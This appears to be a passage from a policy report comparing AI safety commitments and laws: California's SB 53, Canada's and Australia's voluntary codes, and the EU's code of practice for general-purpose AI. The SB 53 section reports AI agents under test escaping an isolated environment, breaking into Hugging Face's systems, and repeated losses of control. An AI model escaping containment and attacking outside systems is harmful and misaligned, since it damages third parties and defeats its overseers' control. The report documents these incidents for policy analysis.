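When the risk is below 5 per cent, both firms do better by racing, even after allowing for that risk. Above 15 per cent, neither would want to race alone. In between, a firm is tempted to race secretly, but the prospect that its rival will soon find out restrains it. At any level of risk, both firms may also race simply because each expects the other to.

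If the model is roughly right, a pledge can help in this middle range because firms can learn from it what their rivals intend, as long as someone can quickly check whether those rivals are doing what they pledged. A framework that a company can loosen without saying so is not much help. Neither is one that never specifies what counts as too dangerous, because nobody can tell when the company has crossed the line. The model also assumes that firms agree about the risk, but some developers probably think they are in the top row of the table and others in the bottom one.

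### California's SB 53

A law can solve part of this problem by binding all the competitors at once. California tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Its successor, SB 53, passed the state Senate 37 to 0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, and took effect in January 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, calls it the first US law to regulate frontier model developers.

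The legislature took SB 53's central idea from what companies were already doing. In its findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, it describes publishing and using these frameworks as an established "industry best practice" among the major developers, but adds that some companies' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. SB 53 therefore requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk and how it secures its model weights. The framework must also cover models used only internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

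A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. This is the largest change from the voluntary system, because a court can now enforce a promise that a company made to reassure the public.

The law has two size thresholds. A developer is covered if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a *large* frontier developer and must publish and follow a framework. The biggest American developers easily exceed both thresholds. Smaller companies, including some that published frameworks after Seoul, have no legal duty to follow them.

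These thresholds spare newcomers most of the cost, so SB 53 probably does little to protect incumbents. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no customers could train a very powerful model without counting as large. It would still have some lighter duties, such as publishing a report when it releases the model. A growing number of dangerous models will also fall below the computing threshold as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

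SB 53 requires each company to follow its own framework but does not set the level of safety, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Zhu's figures don't show this happening so far. Weakenings made up 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before 2026 and 72 per cent in those completed afterwards, though these figures come from only a dozen revisions. A company can also reduce its exposure without weakening existing commitments, by keeping a separate document for legal compliance. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework whose wording closely follows parts of the law. Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. If courts treat only the compliance document as enforceable under the law, the more ambitious promises will remain voluntary.

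The duty to justify changes has not made the changes easier to follow either. Companies failed to spell out 60 per cent of the changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67 per cent in those made after, but there were too few revisions for the difference to mean much. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A company that has just rewritten its framework could do that with almost no extra work.

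### The first tests of the law

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had to publish its framework, but the group could not sue under SB 53. Such disputes are likely to be common, because vague frameworks make it hard to say what counts as a violation.

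A much more serious case arose that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies.

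The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, though the case seems to fit SB 53. The older laws may be more useful to the state. SB 53 caps each penalty at $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The older laws also let the state treat a company's safety assurances as deceptive if its conduct didn't match them, so a public pledge can create legal risk even for a company that SB 53 doesn't cover.

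OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided who is right.

The dispute over incident details may matter as much as the verdict. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones gave anyone the power to demand such records. In September 2026, OpenAI backed California bills to create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). An assessor with access to OpenAI's test records might have noticed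 before Hugging Face did that agents were escaping.

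## Canadian and Australian voluntary codes for laws that were not passed

California eventually turned some of the frontier developers' promises into law, and Canada and Australia planned something similar. Each government published a voluntary code, told companies that binding rules on the same subjects might follow, and later dropped those rules. These cases should help show whether companies follow voluntary codes for their own sake or because they expect a law, but there is little data on what the companies did.

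### Canada's bridge to a law

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, five months before ChatGPT came out. While a parliamentary committee studied the bill, the government consulted on a code for generative AI, heard from 92 respondents, and published the code on 27 September 2023. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) calls it a "critical bridge" to the day the law would come into force.

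The November 2023 version of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* set out measures for firms to apply "in advance of binding regulation" under the act. In its *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce asked for the code to stay voluntary and to last only until the act became law.

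The code contains 18 measures, according to OECD's summary, *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026). Under the code, developers of any advanced generative system should red-team it, assess foreseeable harms and keep a database of reported incidents. If the public can use the system, the developer should also get an outside audit before release and offer a free way to detect content the system generated. The audit is demanding, but the code doesn't require signatories to publish it or send it to the government, and sets no penalty for skipping it.

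Bill C-27 died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains that a new Parliament would have to start again with a new bill. Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister after the election that spring, and in his first speech he promised to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Shankar, 2025, *Canada's new AI minister says he won't 'over-index' on AI regulation*). Later in June, he told The Logic (2025) that the government would not bring back the old bill wholesale but was considering which parts to revive, so a company could still reasonably expect some of it to return. Its return became much less likely in June 2026, when the government published a national AI strategy that the law firm Miller Thomson reads as confirming that comprehensive AI legislation is not planned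 for now.

The government never withdrew the code, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Why artificial intelligence matters* still listed it in November 2026. At some point the department removed the reference to binding regulation from the code's text, but it seems to have overlooked the accompanying FAQ. In June 2026, the department's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* still described the act as before Parliament, 17 months after it died.

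### Australia's two sets of guardrails

Australia published its voluntary code and its proposed law on the same day, 5 September 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia*. The Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) set out ten "guardrails" for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The proposed law would have made ten guardrails compulsory in high-risk settings, nine of them nearly the same as the voluntary ones. The tenth voluntary guardrail was about consulting the people an AI system affects, while the tenth compulsory one would have required conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the requirements.

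The Australian government said that the voluntary standard "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like". It also advised organisations to document their data, partly because a future conformity assessment might require the records. Bloch and Orban (2024), of the law firm Allens, wrote that the new documents foreshadowed the principles likely to appear in mandatory legislation.

On 21 October 2025, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published simpler guidance with six practices, which it describes as an update of the standard. On 2 December, the government released its National AI Plan and dropped the mandatory guardrails. The plan relies on Australia's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", according to a passage quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

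Accounts differ on whether Australia has abandoned its proposed mandatory guardrails or only paused them. The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, call the change a "major reversal" and write that Australia won't implement the guardrails. MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, also reads the plan as ruling them out. But Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, describes a pause. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to keep preparing, because a government can restart a paused proposal fairly quickly.

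### One guardrail in three forms

The fourth guardrail, on testing, shows how the government used a possible law to prepare firms. One of the standard's examples of a risky system is a large retailer's use of facial recognition to identify shoplifters. Under the voluntary guardrail, the retailer would first set out *acceptance criteria*, measurable limits that keep each identified harm under control. It might decide that the system may wrongly flag no more than one customer in 10,000, and no more in one ethnic group than in another. It would record why it chose those limits, test the system on images that the developer hadn't used for training, and report any failures and their causes. The person accountable for the system would then decide whether to switch it on, and staff would keep monitoring it.

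This is good advice, though the retailer still sets the limit itself, as it would under NIST's framework.

The mandatory proposal also covered testing, as Abbott (2024) reported in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. If the law had counted shoplifter detection as high-risk, the retailer could have reused much of its earlier work. The main addition would have been a conformity assessment to show that it had met the requirements. A retailer with a thin test report in 2024 therefore risked having to repeat the tests.

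The 2025 guidance combines testing and monitoring into one of its six practices. The retailer can carry on as before, but it no longer has a conformity assessment to prepare for. Its main remaining risks are a lawsuit, a regulator enforcing an older law, and bad publicity, all of which already existed in 2024. The government has therefore removed one reason to test carefully without adding another.

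### What companies are known to have done

Canada's code had 14 signatories in early November 2023. Eight more organisations joined the existing 22 in May 2024, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), six more, including the bank CIBC and the chipmaker Intel, signed in March 2025, after the bill had died, bringing the total to 46. The total was still 46 in June 2026.

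Companies kept signing for at least two months after the bill died, and then the list stopped growing. They may have lost interest once they stopped expecting a law, but it is also possible that the new government stopped recruiting signatories or that most of the interested organisations had already joined. The six that signed in March may have decided to do so before the bill died in January.

Most of the companies whose models prompted the code are also missing from the list. The government gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama as examples of systems the code should cover, but none of their makers is among the signatories listed by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). Anthropic and Microsoft are not listed either. The signatories do include Cohere, a Canadian model developer, as well as a charity for blind people, Quebec's regulator of real estate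 brokers and a lobby group for technology companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft had made similar promises to the White House two months before the code was published, so their absence doesn't show that they were less careful than the signatories.

Companies' own statements include little about their conduct. In the government's announcements, Cohere's chief executive was "very pleased" with Canada's leadership, the head of the software company OpenText was "honoured" to support the code, and a CIBC executive said the bank was already using generative AI thoughtfully. None of them mentioned a system their company had tested differently, delayed or cancelled because of the code. There seems to be no public audit of whether signatories carry out the 18 measures.

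Australia's standard had no signatories, but on the day of its release the government also published the Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey of 413 executives. While 78 per cent believed their organisation was using AI safely and responsibly, only 29 per cent were right by the survey's own scoring. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of 38 responsible practices. These results rely on executives' own reports, so actual conduct may have been worse. The gap between belief and practice is a good reason to distrust any survey that only asks companies whether they follow a code.

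The available evidence doesn't show whether effort fell in either country. To find out, researchers would need a survey comparable to the 2024 index from after December 2025. The 2024 index is a useful baseline because it predates any effect of the standard. Organisations that use AI only in lower-risk settings could be the comparison group, because the mandatory proposal didn't cover those settings.

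There are reasons to think that some of the effort survived. The Australian standard advised organisations to write the guardrails into contracts with their AI suppliers, and such a contract still binds the supplier after the government has changed its mind. The standard also draws on NIST's framework and the ISO standard for managing AI, which foreign customers may ask about. (The department's website goes further and tells businesses that if they comply with the standard "they will also comply with international laws". No voluntary standard can guarantee that.)

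### Experiments on managers

Because the Canadian and Australian data are thin, the best evidence on how companies respond to the prospect of AI regulation comes from American managers. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey experiment with more than a thousand of them. Randomly assigned groups read about different kinds of regulation: a general AI law, rules from agencies that oversee particular industries, existing law such as liability for injuries, or data privacy law. All the managers then answered questions about the ethics of AI and their plans to use it. Random assignment avoids the selection effects that weaken most studies of voluntary programmes.

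Cuéllar and colleagues found that managers who read about regulation considered safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency more important. They also intended to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side. But they were less inclined to adopt AI and planned to spend less on buying AI software and training employees to use it. Larsen and Lee (2022), two of the researchers, describe this in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* as a trade-off between attention to ethics and the spread of AI.

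The trade-off may be good or bad for safety. A company that decides not to buy an unreliable hiring tool has avoided some harm. But training is often a safety measure, since untrained employees are less likely to notice a system's mistakes. A strategy document, meanwhile, can easily become a formality. A company that moves money from training to strategy could end up using AI less safely even though its written policies have improved.

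The managers also only stated intentions and did not have to act on them. A manager who has just read about regulation may feel that calling privacy unimportant would look bad. Nobody in the experiment was told that an expected law had been cancelled. Cancelling a law would not necessarily reverse the effects by reducing concern for ethics and increasing adoption, because a company that has already hired people to test its models may keep them.

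### Is existing law enough?

The Australian government's main argument is that its laws are largely technology-neutral, so they apply to AI without amendment. According to the law firm Maddocks, the government plans to add targeted reforms where new risks call for them. The 2024 standard had already listed many examples of how existing laws apply to AI. A business may break consumer law if its chatbot misleads customers, or discrimination law if its software rejects applicants because of their race. A careless business may have to compensate people it injures.

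Canada's government puts more weight on adoption. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, reports that only 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and aims for 60 per cent by 2034. Although Solomon has said that Canada can't do without regulation, he has also argued that it can't regulate alone in a way that stifles innovation. The experiment on managers gives this worry some support, since reading about regulation made them less keen to adopt AI.

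Critics doubt that the older laws can regulate AI adequately. QOSHE's *Australia's national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI* (2025), a republished opinion column, calls relying on them "false hope". Many of these laws work only after somebody has suffered harm, discovered that AI was involved and complained. A job applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn why. The testing guardrail was supposed to find such bias before an employer used the system.

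The strategy itself also shows a problem with the adoption argument. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and the government names low trust as one of the main obstacles to adoption. If low trust is holding adoption back, fewer rules might not increase it. Geist (2026), a law professor, accepts that bad legislation carries real risks but argues that the government's most important job is to provide legal frameworks that encourage investment and trust, and that delaying the hard choices doesn't help.

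Canada is still pursuing legislation through two narrower bills introduced in June 2026. Osler's *What Canada's ambitious AI strategy means for business* (2026) describes the approach as targeted rather than comprehensive. Bill C-36 would strengthen privacy law and allow large fines, and Bill C-34 would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026) reports that two safety advocates called C-34 a good first step, but one of them said its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details.

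### Who pays when a law disappears

Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* notes that dropping the guardrails reduces the compliance burden on companies. This helps companies that had waited, but those that had already prepared can't recover what they spent. According to the voluntary standard, good practice would give organisations a competitive advantage. It may, if customers can recognise good practice and will pay for it. Otherwise, careful companies have higher costs than their rivals without gaining an advantage.

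Companies that prepared for laws that were not passed probably lost less than they spent. Suppose a lender spent $1.5 million preparing for the Australian guardrails, with $0.9 million going to tests that found real faults in its software and $0.6 million to arranging records for a conformity assessment that will never happen. If finding the faults was worth at least what the tests cost, the lender wasted only the $0.6 million. A rival that did nothing saved the full $1.5 million but may still have similar faults in its own software.

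The government may also find it harder to get companies to prepare early for its next proposal. In the earlier example, acting before a rule was adopted was cheaper only if the rule had more than a one-in-three chance of adoption. A company that in 2024 gave the Australian guardrails a 50 per cent chance would have prepared. If it gives the next proposal only a 25 per cent chance because the guardrails were not passed, it will wait, even if the government is serious this time.

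Canadian companies face this choice again. The government plans a voluntary certification programme for trustworthy AI products. In 2026, Miller Thomson advised businesses to assess their systems against the programme's expected requirements and to prepare for new privacy rules by mapping how data moves through those systems. As with NIST's planned standards for AI agents, the safest preparation is work that will be useful whatever the government decides, such as mapping data.

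## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and its drafts

The European Union passed its AI law before finishing its voluntary code, whereas Canada and Australia wrote voluntary codes to prepare companies for laws that they then dropped. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Companies that refuse to sign the code still have those duties. The drafting process was unusually public. The code's writers circulated three drafts before the final text and explained many of their changes, so we can see what companies asked for and how much of it they got.

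### What signing the code does

Under the Act, a model's *provider* is the company that puts it on the European market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate each model, including by deliberately attacking it; assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale harms specific to the most capable models; report serious incidents; and secure the model and its hardware. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

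The Act gives little detail on these duties. Legislators added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, and formal technical standards could not be ready in time. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice to use until standards exist. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models.

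Providers that sign the code of practice can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow it. Providers that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the same duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a law firm's commentary on the first draft, calls this "comply or explain" and predicts that the final code will heavily influence how the Commission interprets the Act for everyone.

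Suppose Company A signs the code and Company B does not. If the Commission asks about the risk of cyberattacks, A can answer with the report the code calls for. B has to make its own case that its tests satisfy the Act, to officials who will compare those tests with the code. B will probably do much of what the code recommends, or write a long explanation of why it didn't.

Following the EU code of practice doesn't fully protect a company. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), by a co-author of the code, reproduces the final text, which states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The code therefore offers weaker protection than a true safe harbour, such as the defence in the Texas AI law.

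### The authors and their timetable

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests.

About 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting process, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They could speak, question the chairs and answer polls in working groups. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 written submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

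The chairs published the drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants had 14 days to comment on the first, 27 days (over Christmas) on the second and 19 days on the third. A company with a policy department can meet such deadlines more easily than a charity with two employees.

The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect on 2 August. A company that wanted to be ready on the first day therefore had to work from the drafts. It had less reason to hurry, though, because the Commission could not enforce the duties for another year. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a campaign group's guide, describes this as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts only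 in August 2027, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### Two provisions from first draft to final text

The table tracks two of the safety chapter's most disputed provisions, on when outsiders must evaluate a model before its release and on which risks every signatory must assess.

| Version | Outside evaluation before release | Risks that every signatory must assess |
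|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent testing, without a definition | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only if the provider can't show that the model adds no risk to those already on the market, or lacks the expertise to assess it | The same, with automated AI research now part of loss of human oversight |
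| Third draft, March 2025 | Harder for a provider to avoid | Cyberattacks; weapons; loss of control; manipulation |
| Final text, July 2025 | Required unless the model is similarly safe to a known one, or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator | The same four as in the third draft |

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) called for providers to have their models independently tested before release, by the AI Office or suitable outside evaluators. It did not settle how much testing would be enough, and it sought feedback on when such testing might be counterproductive.

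Providers objected to the provision on outside testing, saying that too few qualified evaluators existed, that the tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the provision might become a system of official pre-approval. Others wanted stricter testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) argues in an entry in the German parliament's lobby register that the code should require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

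The chairs sought a compromise in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) by limiting outside assessment to the two situations in the table. Even then, a provider could rely on its own tests if it had searched for an assessor in good faith and found none. The chairs responded to the fear of pre-approval by pointing out that the results were due only when the model went on sale. A provider could also release a model over its assessors' objections if it recorded the disagreement.

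This version had two weaknesses. Providers judged for themselves whether they had enough expertise, which the biggest developers could most easily claim. A provider could also skip outside tests if a rival's model was already as dangerous, which encourages the gradual decline in standards that critics of AI companies' own frameworks worry about.

The chairs then tightened the provision. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticized much of the third draft but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has no exemption for in-house expertise. A provider that claims it can't find an evaluator must have searched early, including through a public call open for at least 20 business days. It must also allow for the extra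 uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A provider can skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe as a *reference model*. The provider must know the reference model well, so it will usually choose its own earlier model or one whose weights it can examine.

For example, a developer's tests might show that its new model is much better than the last one at finding security holes, but no more persuasive. Under the second draft, the developer could have avoided outside evaluation by citing its own security team and a rival's equally capable model. The final text would require it to use outside evaluators for cyberattacks, but probably not for manipulation. The provision grew weaker after providers complained and then stronger again, which suggests that companies did not simply get their way.

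Discrimination was the main risk removed from the code's compulsory list. The first two drafts included it, but the third moved it to a list of further risks for providers to consider. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited the narrower range of risks when it said the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft.

A reasonable legal argument supports the change. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only harms specific to the most capable models, and a simple model can reject job applicants because of their race just as easily as an advanced one. Other parts of the Act deal with AI in hiring and lending. The argument against the change is that thousands of products may use the same model, so a bias in it can spread to all of them before anyone tests each one.

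The AI platform company Hugging Face objected to the list for a different reason. Its *EU AI Act* argues that the first draft gave too much weight to remote and speculative risks, following definitions that some large developers had put forward. This argument looks less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's own systems, in July 2026. But the company was right to ask where the list came from. One of the chairs' published criteria for including a risk was "established practice", meaning that providers or scientists had already shown how to assess part of it. This criterion is sensible, since nobody can test for something they can't measure, but it also means that developers' earlier choices about what to research influenced what the code would require them to examine.

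Under the final text, providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. They decide for themselves whether the risks they find are systemic, so a provider that doesn't want to test for discrimination can probably justify not doing so.

### What else fell out of the drafts

The second draft contained sample key performance indicators, numerical targets for checking whether a provider had kept a commitment. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German lobby register, called for more flexible targets and objected to prescribing a percentage of engineering hours. The third draft had no indicators, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version.

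Some of the dropped targets would have been of little use. One required providers to have a written procedure for 100 per cent of their commitments, which any company could achieve by writing a long enough document. Others would have been useful. One called for outside researchers to get access to a released model within 30 days of asking. Officials could easily have checked that, and a company could have met it only by letting researchers in. The industry paper objected to the terms of access, which it said went far beyond current norms. The final code still gives outside evaluators free access after release, but without the 30-day target.

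The chairs also removed a first-draft rule that required providers to send the AI Office the same safety report they use to decide on a release. The rule would have made it difficult to keep a candid report for executives and a reassuring one for officials. Respondents warned that, under the rule, company lawyers might insist on approving research into systemic risks before it starts. NIST's framework raises the same problem, since written evidence of a danger can hurt a company that looked for it. Under the replacement, providers explain why they decided to release the model, and they can write that explanation after the decision.

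The first draft called for yearly reviews of the safety framework, and the second called for reviews every six months. The industry paper argued that this would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork, and the final text returned to yearly reviews, with earlier ones if something important changes. This was probably an improvement, as long as companies recognise important changes when they happen.

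### Whether companies acted on the drafts

If companies were complying with the drafts in advance, their safety policies should have moved closer to the drafts before August 2025. Many companies did publish or revise a policy in the months before then, but the Seoul deadline is a more obvious reason than the code. Before the drafting began, companies had promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025, which fell between the second and third drafts. The dates alone therefore don't show that the code led to these policies.

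Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, two months after the third draft of the code, and outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments. This is evidence against the idea that the drafts led companies to strengthen their policies, though one company's revision can't settle the question.

A close match between the code and companies' policies wouldn't show that the code shaped those policies, because the drafters may have copied them. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that the third draft largely drew on existing practices and on promises that companies had already made. It concluded that the code would work more as a compliance tool than as a way of "robustly raising the bar". The order of events supports the view that the code followed the companies. Anthropic published its first framework 14 months before the chairs' first draft, which called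 on every provider of a systemic-risk model to adopt something similar. The second draft also called for providers to keep their frameworks in line with the state of the art, taking into account what other companies had published.

A better test would use measures that no company had adopted before the drafts. Suppose a draft contains 20 measures, of which 15 were already in some company's policy and 5 were new. A year later, the average company has gone from 6 of the 15 existing measures to 10 but has adopted none of the new ones. Companies have become more alike, but they could have learned from each other or been keeping the promises they made in Seoul. If they had adopted 3 of the 5 new measures, the drafts would be a much more likely cause. The 20-day public call for evaluators would be a good measure to test, since a company has little other reason to hold one.

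The evidence that companies prepared for enforcement is better. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the code, which it had signed a year earlier. The timing suggests that the start of enforcement motivated companies more than the start of the duties did. However, explaining how existing work fits the code doesn't show that OpenAI changed that work.

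A code that copies the best companies' practices can also be worthwhile. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median safety framework scored only about a third of what a company could reach by combining the best existing practices, so a code based on them would demand a good deal of most developers. It would also make the practices harder to abandon quietly. The final text requires providers to record how and why they update their frameworks, which Zhu found companies often failed to do voluntarily. But this record goes to the AI Office, and the public gets only summaries, and only where necessary.

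### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including those seven companies and Anthropic. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

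Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, but refusing to sign may leave it freer to dispute what its duties mean. For instance, Meta could argue that its internal tests satisfy the Act without an outside evaluator, which would be awkward for a signatory that had promised to use one.

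xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Commission expects it to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. xAI's choice is a little surprising, because the safety chapter is the longest and most technical of the three. Perhaps a developer that already has a safety framework finds that chapter cheaper than changing how it collects training data.

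Mistral's signature may be one of the more important ones. The company promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and still hadn't done so by the end of 2025. If it provides a model classed as posing systemic risk, the code requires it to give the AI Office a framework, and the Commission can now take action if the company's safety measures fall short of the AI Act.

Nearly all the leading Western developers signed the code, so Meta is the only non-signatory among them available for comparison, and it has the same legal duties as the signatories.

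### Smaller developers

The safety chapter does not apply to most small developers. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI put the number of models covered in early 2025 at about 25. The drafters expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at any one time. The institute also describes the cost of testing and reporting as a small fraction of what these companies spend on computing power to train a model.

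The code has lighter duties for small companies. The first draft exempted them from some copyright provisions. Under the final text, small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may put less detail into their safety reports. A company that modifies someone else's model is responsible only for the modification. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. As downloadable models improve, more developers will be able to use this exemption.

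The rule on reference models puts newcomers at a disadvantage, though the chairs may not have intended this. An established developer can compare its new model with its previous one and hire outside evaluators only for the risks that have grown, but a newcomer has no previous model. If outside evaluation cost €0.5 million for each of the four compulsory risks, an established developer whose new model was more dangerous only in cybersecurity would pay €0.5 million, while a newcomer would pay €2 million. The newcomer could avoid some of that cost by using a suitable downloadable model as its reference. Even the full €2 million would be only 1 per cent of a €200 million training budget, so the disadvantage probably won't decide who enters the market.

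Fines could be more serious for small firms. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with an annual turnover of €20 million, that is 75 per cent of turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but a cautious investor may still consider the maximum.

### Two complaints about legitimacy

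Civil society groups complained that companies had privileged access to the code's drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, reported in 2025 that big technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The separate workshops are the clearest example. Companies also had the resources to keep lobbying. Google Germany (2025) declared six papers on the code in the German lobby register and had sent one of them three weeks before the first draft was published.

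The Commission responded by promising to share the workshop minutes with all participants, and for the final round the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Act itself also treats providers differently, letting the AI Office invite all of them to help draw up a code, while civil society groups and academics may "support the process".

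There is a practical case for that difference, because providers know how their tests work and have to carry out whatever the code requires. But the people in those workshops also had the most to gain from a weaker text, and reading the minutes afterwards did not let other groups answer a claim while the chairs were considering it. The chairs largely conceded this when they offered other groups workshops in the third round, but by then they had already rewritten the code twice.

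Industry made the opposite complaint, that the drafts went beyond the law. Freshfields thought the first draft introduced obligations not in the Act. The industry paper on the second draft accused the chairs, among other things, of confusing the Act's recitals with its articles. The recitals are introductory paragraphs that help readers interpret the law, but only the articles create duties.

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who should do it. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing, and the chairs relied on it to defend the code's provision on outside evaluation. A company could fairly reply that the law allows either kind of testing and so doesn't require the external kind. The chairs could reply that the code is voluntary and a provider may use another adequate method. That is legally correct, but less convincing if the Commission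 in practice judges every other method against the code. American courts ask whether an agency could have enforced a duty without its guidance, and by that test the public call for evaluators would look like a new duty.

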